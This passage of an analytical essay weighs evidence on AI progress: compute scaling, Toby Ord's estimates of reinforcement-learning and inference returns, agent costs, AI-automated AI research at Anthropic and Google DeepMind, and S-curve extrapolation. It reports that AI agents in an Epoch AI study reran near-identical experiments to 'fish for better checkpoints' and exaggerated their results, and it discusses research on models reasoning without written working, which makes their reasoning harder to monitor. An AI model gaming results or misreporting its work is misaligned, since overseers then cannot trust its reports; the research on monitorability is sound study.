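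The "soon" half of the argument is less secure than the "much later" half. It depends on the assumption that the next few tenfold increases are as likely to be enough as any others. Someone with good reason to think that general AI needs ten more orders of magnitude should expect it much later, and the rapid growth before 2030 would hardly change that. The argument also shows only that the chance of general AI falls after the fast years, not how high it is during them.

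Better algorithms could undermine the forecast of a long wait. Ord expects extra compute to become about half as important to progress, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards. But he accepts that a new way of using compute might take over whenever an old one runs out, as happened repeatedly in chip-making. Algorithms would also matter more once compute grew slowly. In the table, the yearly chance after 2030 is more than four times as high if algorithms keep improving at the same pace than if they stop improving. They may not keep that pace, though, because researchers seem to need growing amounts of compute to find and exploit new methods.

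Cheaper hardware would also help, because with flat budgets it would be the main source of growth in compute. But Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour of chip time had risen by about 30% that year, as demand outran supply. The rise reflects a shortage rather than a halt in chip design, but it means developers can't count on prices falling smoothly.

Spending might also keep growing if AI becomes useful enough to pay for it. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that AI able to replace much of their labour would justify investing trillions of dollars. This applies mainly to AI that is already close to general. If AI in 2030 can do only a modest share of people's work, developers will have to improve it on slowly growing budgets, making a long wait for transformative AI more likely.

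## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as further ways to scale

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by using more compute for pre-training. Since late 2024 they have also used large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning and for *inference*, which means running a finished model. Many models now write out long passages of reasoning before they answer, and using more compute per answer in this way is called *inference scaling*. If these newer uses of compute bring good returns, the rising cost of pre-training and the shortage of text are much weaker objections to the ten-year claim. Toby Ord argues that the returns are poor and that the gains available for little extra compute are nearly exhausted.

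### How training and longer reasoning work together

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model writes out its reasoning, or *chain of thought*, each time it attempts a problem. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 16 attempts per problem. Their method compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. If four of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25, so a correct attempt counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. If all 16 fail or all succeed, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

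Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company saw its first convincing results with reasoning models in mid-2023. OpenAI announced the first of these models, o1, in September 2024.

Training of this kind also teaches models to make good use of much longer reasoning, and Ord tried to measure how much of the improvement comes from the extra length. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier model, often called Sonnet 3.6, which he assumed was its starting point. Sonnet 3.7 had been tested with several limits on its reasoning, so he could estimate its score if it used no more tokens than the older model. Any advantage it still had came from better use of the same number of tokens, and he attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

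| Test | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Harder competition mathematics (OTIS Mock AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Two Epoch AI researchers, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had earlier suggested that the gains split about evenly between training and longer reasoning. They turned off Sonnet 3.7's "thinking" to isolate the effect of training, but it still wrote about twice as much reasoning as the older model. Ord's correction for this seems right, though it covers only one pair of models.

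The percentages still understate the contribution of reinforcement learning. On the first test, Sonnet 3.7 used up to 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor, and it could use them well only because of its training. Most of the gain required both the training and the extra tokens. The split between them matters mainly for costs, because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

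### Reading OpenAI's charts

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used for each answer. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could tell that both axes were logarithmic and spanned a factor of about 100.

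The score rose from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. Because the second gain is about half as large, Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. This rounds up somewhat, since 33 points per hundredfold increase would imply a factor of about 4,000. But a later OpenAI graph, which combines the training of o1 with that of its successor o3, fits the higher figure better, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude.

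On these figures, ten times more reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as three times more inference. Ord checked this against newer models. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o1 does need about three times as many tokens to match o3. Similarly, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. That would fit the pattern if OpenAI had increased reinforcement learning tenfold again, but Ord is inferring that increase from the pattern he is testing.

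The argument so far rests on measurements, although Ord had to read them off one company's graphs and most concern a single kind of test. His next step, estimating how much more reinforcement learning would bring an improvement similar to a new GPT generation, is much less certain. Each generation up to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Ord cites two estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000 times more inference. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, he estimates that it would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

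Ord calls this an educated guess, and small errors in it change the answer greatly. If a hundredfold increase in training were worth 300 times more inference instead of 1,000, the answer would fall from a million to 90,000. The calculation also assumes that a ratio from a mathematics competition holds for the much broader improvement between GPT generations.

However, there is good reason to expect poor returns. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

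### The end of the cheap gains

Poor returns hardly mattered at first because developers used so little compute for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. In the table, a developer starts with reinforcement learning compute at 1% of pre-training compute and repeatedly multiplies it by ten while leaving pre-training unchanged.

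| Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | From 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| From 10% to 100% | From 1.1 to 2 | 1.8-fold |
| From 100% to 1,000% | From 2 to 11 | 5.5-fold |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | From 11 to 101 | 9.2-fold |

On Ord's reading of the graphs, each row brings the same gain, but the first costs almost nothing and the last costs nearly ten times as much as all the training before it. Ord estimates that by October 2025 developers had increased the amount of reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by roughly half a million. Ord rounds this up to a million and applies it to Grok 4, which the company xAI trained on 200,000 chips. Training at that scale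 would need a million data centres with 200,000 chips each and would use five years of the world's electricity.

The arithmetic is sound, but it is unclear when scaling reinforcement learning stopped being cheap. Ord's evidence is a chart from the launch of Grok 4, which suggested that xAI had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. He expected that reinforcement learning compute could grow perhaps another tenfold at a tolerable price.

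If reinforcement learning already uses most of the compute in training, it can grow only as fast as total training compute. At fourfold growth a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years. So if Ord's guess is right, more reinforcement learning with present methods would produce about one GPT-sized improvement over the whole period of the ten-year claim. Even that would require compute to keep growing fourfold a year, a pace that Epoch AI doubts the industry can sustain much beyond 2030.

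### Ceilings and better recipes

Ord's extrapolation holds the training method fixed. Khatri and colleagues studied what happens when it changes, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

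Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the initial pass rate. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

In one of their comparisons, B was about 2. At that value, quadrupling compute takes the model from 20% of the possible gain to 80%, and quadrupling it again takes the model to 98%. Progress is much faster than on Ord's straight line, but it levels off much sooner.

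The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one experiment, doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling than a smaller one, and overtook the smaller one's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This is probably because a stronger model occasionally solves some hard problems that a weaker model never solves, which gives it successes to learn from.

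This weakens Ord's case in one respect. He treats reinforcement learning and pre-training as alternatives, but a better pre-trained model makes reinforcement learning more productive, so a developer who improves both should do better than his comparison implies. But a sixfold saving is tiny compared with a factor of a million, and if higher ceilings depend on larger models, developers will still have to pay for pre-training.

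Khatri and colleagues also showed that returns can be predictable by accurately forecasting the second half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from the first half. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that forecasts don't reach much further than this doubling of compute. Its experiments support predictions up to about twice the compute in mathematics, with more variation in coding and planning. It also finds that the plateau usually appears only very late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Before then, a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis fits the results about as well as the S-curve.

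So Ord's straight line and Khatri's ceiling may describe different parts of the same curve, as Ord supposes. We can't use either to predict what a thousandfold increase would do, because developers would have changed the model, the problems and the method by then.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

If reinforcement learning becomes too expensive, developers can still let models reason for longer. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord examined what this costs for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. METR's time horizons (the length of software task that a model completes half the time) were growing exponentially, and Ord asked whether the cost of those tasks was growing even faster.

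He defined an agent's hourly cost as the price of attempting a task divided by the hours a skilled person would need for it. METR couldn't just give him the total costs of its tests, because it runs each model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far longer. Instead he used a METR graph of how each model's time horizon grows with spending on a task.

When a person does the work, an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task, and an engineer's time costs at least $120 an hour. AI models cost more per hour as tasks get longer, counting the hours a person would need. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. Grok 4's hourly cost rose from 40 cents at its lowest to $13 at the point where its performance began to level off. o3 was the most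 expensive, at $350 an hour for tasks of an hour and a half.

These prices are per attempt, and half of the attempts fail. An attempt by GPT-5 at a two-hour task cost about $240, so each success cost about $480 on average. Two hours of an engineer's time also cost about $240 at the lowest rate on the graph.

Ord found that models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. He calls this moderate evidence that METR's trend relies partly on growth in spending that can't continue, and expects the practical use of agents to fall increasingly behind what they can do in tests. The evidence is thinner than the title of his essay suggests. It covers only a handful of models and uses METR's price estimates for OpenAI's reasoning models, which may be too high. Ord also didn't plot hourly cost against release date, which would show most directly whether costs are rising over time.

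The best reply is that a given ability gets cheaper after it first appears. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes an estimate that the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability halves every six to eight months. If that continues, an agent that costs ten times too much will become affordable in about two years, and after about three years thirty times as much reasoning will cost no more than the original amount did. High prices would then delay the use of each new ability without preventing it.

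The delay could still grow if each new generation of agents started out more expensive than the last. More efficient software also may not make agents cheaper to use while a chip shortage is raising the price of renting chips.

The cost of longer reasoning matters more for transformative AI than for general AI. One very expensive system would show that people can build general AI, but transformative AI has to be affordable enough to do a large share of the world's work. Longer reasoning also limits how many systems can run at once. If each copy of a model needed 30 times as many tokens for the same work, a developer with enough chips for 300,000 copies could run only 10,000 at the same speed. That weakens the suggestion that AI could become dangerous through numbers alone, at least until running costs fall.

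### Longer thinking or more intelligence

Ord thinks inference scaling gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent. He also believed that pre-training had stalled and reinforcement learning was near its limit, so he ended his essay on reinforcement learning by suggesting that "we may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

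One way to test this is to stop models from writing out their reasoning. If recent models are better only because they think for longer, they should do little better than older ones when they have to answer at once. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run such tests because people can't monitor reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that oversight is getting more difficult. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in AISI's tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had managed only problems that take them about six minutes.

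The rise from six minutes to 40 is strong evidence that recent progress does not come only from longer written reasoning. It is too large to dismiss, even though the minutes are only estimates of difficulty and competition mathematics is a narrow test.

Better pre-training seems to explain much of the gain. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that unwritten reasoning improves as the *perplexity* of the pre-trained model falls. Perplexity is another way to express loss. A perplexity of seven means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. The study links reinforcement learning to a different ability, controlling what appears in the written reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*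 (2026), the blogger draganover also collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are better at tasks done without written reasoning.

Ord was therefore partly right, since reinforcement learning doesn't appear to be the main source of this ability. But he was too quick to dismiss pre-training, which has kept improving in ways that make models more capable before they write any reasoning. OpenAI now takes that improvement seriously enough that Pachocki has proposed perplexity as a standard for comparing developers' models and has published some of the company's measurements (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

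This does not settle the matter, because better data and algorithms also lower perplexity. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter from METR who thinks that gains in compute efficiency, rather than larger amounts of compute, account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Ord's worry was about how much extra compute improves models, so a model that improved through better methods would not refute him.

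The design of the newer models also makes it harder to separate thinking longer from being more intelligent. Wang and colleagues found that some changes in architecture improve unwritten reasoning too, and draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*, a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. If so, some of its ability to reason without writing comes from extra computation on each token, which is also a way of thinking longer. Users would still have to pay for that computation with every answer.

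To the extent that the gains come from better pre-training, future gains again depend on how far loss can fall. Hoffmann's formula suggests that halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times more compute, and reinforcement learning does not lower that figure. Reinforcement learning can make a better pre-trained model more useful, which raises the value of each reduction in loss, but developers still have to find the compute, data or algorithms to achieve the reduction.

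## Whether AI research done by AI offsets the slowdown

Finding better algorithms takes more and more research, and until recently developers could get more research only by hiring people and buying chips. AI systems can now do part of the work, which is the main reply to the argument from falling research productivity. Under the growth law, progress holds steady as long as research input grows fast enough, and a company may be able to double the AI labour it uses every few months, which it can't do with its staff of expert researchers.

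AI companies already rely on AI for research work. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says its researchers use the model GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude could handle the incremental work between major new ideas, and that people made fewer than a tenth of the decisions about direction. It also said that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help.

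Reports that AI is speeding up AI research mostly describe activity, which can grow much faster than progress. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. But AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job, and when code is easy to produce, people are tempted to build things of little value.

### The slowest step

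The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is essential but hard to improve. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and one-tenth doesn't change, the whole process runs only ten times faster. More generally,

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (unchanged share + improved share ÷ its speed-up)

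If AI made nine-tenths of the work ten times as fast, the whole would go 5.3 times as fast. If AI made the same nine-tenths a hundred times as fast, the whole would go only 9.2 times as fast, and the remaining tenth would take up 92% of the time.

Experiments are the most likely bottleneck in AI research. Testing an idea for a better training method requires training models with and without it, which takes chips and time. If experiments take up half of research time and can't be sped up, infinitely fast thinking would only double the speed of research. But that limit applies only if researchers keep running the same experiments, and they may find ways to learn as much from fewer or smaller ones.

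### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Two inputs are *substitutes* if more of one can make up for less of the other, like buses and trains for a commuter. They are *complements* if each is of little use without the other, like bicycle frames and wheels. If research labour and compute for experiments are substitutes, extra AI labour can keep speeding up research even if the stock of chips stays fixed. If they are strong complements, the AI systems will spend most of their time waiting for experimental results.

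Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are substitutes if the value is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same compute, if the two inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour | Unlimited labour |
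|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times as fast | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

Thinking can replace some experiments. AI systems doing research could catch bugs before a run wastes computing time, stop hopeless runs early, and design tests that give the same answer with smaller models. However, small tests can miss ideas that help most at large scale, such as the transformer.

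Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute came out as substitutes when they simply counted research compute, but as complements when they allowed for the growing size of the leading models.

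The price of an experiment depends on how large it has to be. Arithmetic operations became much cheaper relative to a researcher's pay, and companies bought far more of them per researcher, which looks like substituting computation for labour. But leading models also grew enormously. If an experiment is informative only when it comes close to their size, experiments became more expensive, and companies kept paying for them instead of relying on extra staff. The dispute is therefore about how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Data from four companies over ten years can't settle this, especially since nearly all the labour was human.

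Many calculations therefore assume a middle value. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which implies an elasticity of exactly 1. In this formula, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if compute stays the same.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed pool of compute. They discussed this with Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil put the chance of such an explosion of self-improvement within three years at 10% to 20%, because he thinks there is too little evidence for a higher estimate, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

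### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI labour is already speeding up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's researchers spent eleven weeks on the study. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they reviewed staff surveys and internal data on staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepts no payment for such work (Chan and Huamani, 2026: *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

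The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

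METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which a critic would want to see. Still, the researchers don't seem to have simply found what they expected. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Mowshowitz says METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

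Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute it uses to train its final models. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute for experiments stays the same, but only twice as much if that compute also doubles. Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so actual figures could overturn the argument. If the argument is right, though, much of the acceleration would fade once Anthropic could no longer expand its compute so quickly.

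### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the overall pace requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Effective compute grows through both better software and more training compute. If only software speeds up, it has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
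2. Software progress needs compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the elasticity is 1, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. After several months, Cotra thinks, it may be about ten times the original amount.

The first step is slightly harder with Ord's figures. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, algorithms have to improve about 3.3 times as fast to double the overall pace.

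Cotra's tenfold increase in labour is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, rather than adding ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits surprisingly well, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which AI does seem to speed programmers up.

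### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organisational investment.

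Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, appeared to say something different in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The company's position may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, but both could be true. If each improvement takes more research than the last, AI could supply much of the extra labour while the pace stays the same. Google DeepMind would then be like the chip-makers, who had to keep expanding their research to hold a steady pace.

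### Agents working alone

Two experiments tested whether AI can carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first. Epoch AI chose a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper that introduced the technique. Each model got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing method.

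Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Sol also seems to have reached this result by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". They also exaggerated the results in their reports, so a person would have to check everything. Newer models that probably had the paper in their training data still fell short of its result, which suggests that models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

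Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a more open-ended task. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional chip time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. One paper got a 2 on a six-point scale and the other got a 1, both clear rejections.

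The two agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered that part of a survey had expected them to get stuck on errors. But they lacked research judgment. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after weak tests, and both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers found serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing course.

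Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. But two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents' papers were poor enough that this bias probably didn't change the outcome.

Agents do much better when a computer can score their work. Kirgis and colleagues cite several such tasks on which agents beat human experts, including making a small language model train faster. But even on this kind of task, Prime Intellect found in a later experiment that no run produced a fundamentally new method and that the techniques that worked best resembled published ones.

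### How these findings fit together

The results at Anthropic and the two failed research projects are compatible, because METR measured how fast a company improves when people and AI work together, while the two projects tested what AI can do alone. An engineer can work much faster with an agent that writes code and runs experiments, even if that agent would choose the wrong question.

The estimate of a tenfold speed-up is harder to reconcile with the failures. If choosing questions and judging results takes a fifth of a researcher's time, and AI doesn't help with those tasks, no researcher can become more than five times as fast. So either these tasks take less than a tenth of a researcher's time, or AI helps people with them despite doing them badly alone, or the true speed-up is smaller and extra compute explains more of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues. Figures for how much compute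 Anthropic uses for experiments would help decide between these explanations.

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where reinforcement learning works best. Models could be improving twice as fast at these tasks but much less than twice as fast at managing a project or choosing what to study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is raising a known score. If most of it is raising known scores, agents with poor judgment could still speed it up a great deal.

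The experiments also used older or weaker models than Anthropic's staff had. Companies use models before releasing them, and run them with far more compute than outsiders can afford. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Repeating the two experiments with the newest models would show whether research judgment is improving as fast as engineering.

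### Holding the pace and raising it

AI can answer the objection from falling research productivity by supplying enough extra labour to keep the pace of progress from dropping, even if it doesn't accelerate progress. The amount of labour needed depends on how fast compute grows.

Suppose software becomes three times as efficient each year, the returns parameter r is 1.4 (the central estimate for computer vision), and labour and compute for experiments matter equally, with an elasticity of 1. The combined research input must then grow about 2.2-fold a year to sustain that pace. If AI does all the research, its labour grows with the number of chips available to run it and the efficiency of its software. The table compares the labour growth needed for steady progress with the growth AI would supply.

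| Yearly growth in compute | Growth in labour needed | Growth in AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.2-fold | 12-fold |
| 1.35-fold | 3.6-fold | 4.1-fold |
| None | 4.8-fold | 3-fold |

While compute grows fourfold a year, hiring 20% more people each year would be enough to keep software progress steady, so AI labour can accelerate it. If budgets level off and compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 35% a year, AI labour is just enough to keep progress steady. If compute stops growing, software progress slows even with AI doing all the research. Compute accounts for half of the research input, so when only labour grows, an r of 1.4 is effectively 0.7, below the threshold of 1 for explosive growth.

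Research labour can grow faster than the last column suggests because AI does a larger share of the work each year. That extra growth ends once AI does all of it.

If growth in compute slowed and software progress held steady, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year instead of twelvefold. To restore the old rate, software would have to improve about ninefold a year, which would require labour to grow 17-fold a year. AI would supply only about 12-fold growth. On these assumptions, AI labour can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but not a sharp slowdown in compute growth as well.

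The second conclusion depends heavily on r. If r were about 1.6 instead of 1.4, AI labour would grow just fast enough to sustain ninefold software progress. Estimates of r for AI software range from below 1.4 to above 1.6, and they mostly count researchers, not compute for experiments, so we can't tell from them whether r for AI research is high enough.

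## Extending trends, predicting plateaus and the record up to 2026

Nobody can measure the returns to AI research well enough to calculate when progress will slow, so both sides argue from past trends. Dung extrapolates the scaling trend to general AI, while critics point to other trends that flattened. Several critics have also predicted roughly when AI progress would flatten, and some of those forecasts can be checked as of December 2026.

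### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of a *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat every improvement in AI programs as progress towards human-level AI. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus objects that climbing a hill doesn't assure anyone of reaching the sky. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), quotes his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

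A monkey climbing a tree does get closer to the moon, and a graph of its height would rise steadily without showing that the tree has a top. Similarly, Dung could be right that every important ability improves with scale, and scaling could still stop well short of general AI.

But the comparison doesn't show whether AI is climbing a tree. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3. Deep Blue and Watson led to little beyond their own tasks. Someone who dismissed all three in 2021 would have been right about those two but badly wrong about GPT-3, whose method, predicting text on a very large scale, became the foundation of today's leading models.

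Dreyfus thought common sense was the obstacle to AI. Current models have overcome much of that obstacle, but the AI that ordered 120 eggs for the Stockholm café still lacked some common sense.

### Forecasts of infinity

Long extrapolations have a poor record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling of coal output, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). A 1960 formula by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, which Thorstad cites, gave an infinite human population in November 2026. The actual population that month was a little over eight billion.

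The case supports Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion more than it supports doubts that general AI will arrive. Von Foerster's formula gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4 billion, and 5.0 billion for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion. It failed badly only later, giving nearly 11 billion for 2010, when there were 7 billion. The formula gave good forecasts for thirty years, even though it was absurd in the long run. If general AI is only a few years of progress away, a trend that must eventually end could still last long enough to reach it.

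Forecasters also predict plateaus too early. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives two examples. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, but the rates kept falling. Year after year, energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off, but solar power kept growing at the same rate.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

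Theodore Modis, who says he has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone in history, argues that the choice between these cases is easy. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he holds that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an *S-curve*, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve. Such a curve starts out like an exponential, is steepest halfway up, and then flattens towards a ceiling. The total number of cases in an epidemic often follows one, because the disease eventually runs out of people to infect.

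The standard formula is

level = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

where t is the time since the midpoint, in suitable units. The exponential that the curve resembles at first is ceiling × e^t. Dividing one by the other gives a simple rule. When the curve has reached 5% of its ceiling, it is 5% below the exponential, and its growth rate is 5% lower than at the start. The same holds for any other percentage.

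METR's time horizons illustrate how hard this is to detect. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the time horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023 (95% interval: 107 to 161 days). The table shows how a doubling time that began at 131 days would change if the horizon were following an S-curve.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Growth still to come | Doubling time at the current growth rate |
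|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold | 132 days |
| 5% | 5% | 20-fold | 138 days |
| 13% | 13% | 8-fold | 151 days |
| 50% | 50% | 2-fold | 262 days |

Even at 13% of the ceiling, the longer doubling time would be within METR's margin of error. Most of the doublings would be over before anyone could clearly see the slowdown. Until then, ceilings at eight and a thousand times the present level would look much the same.

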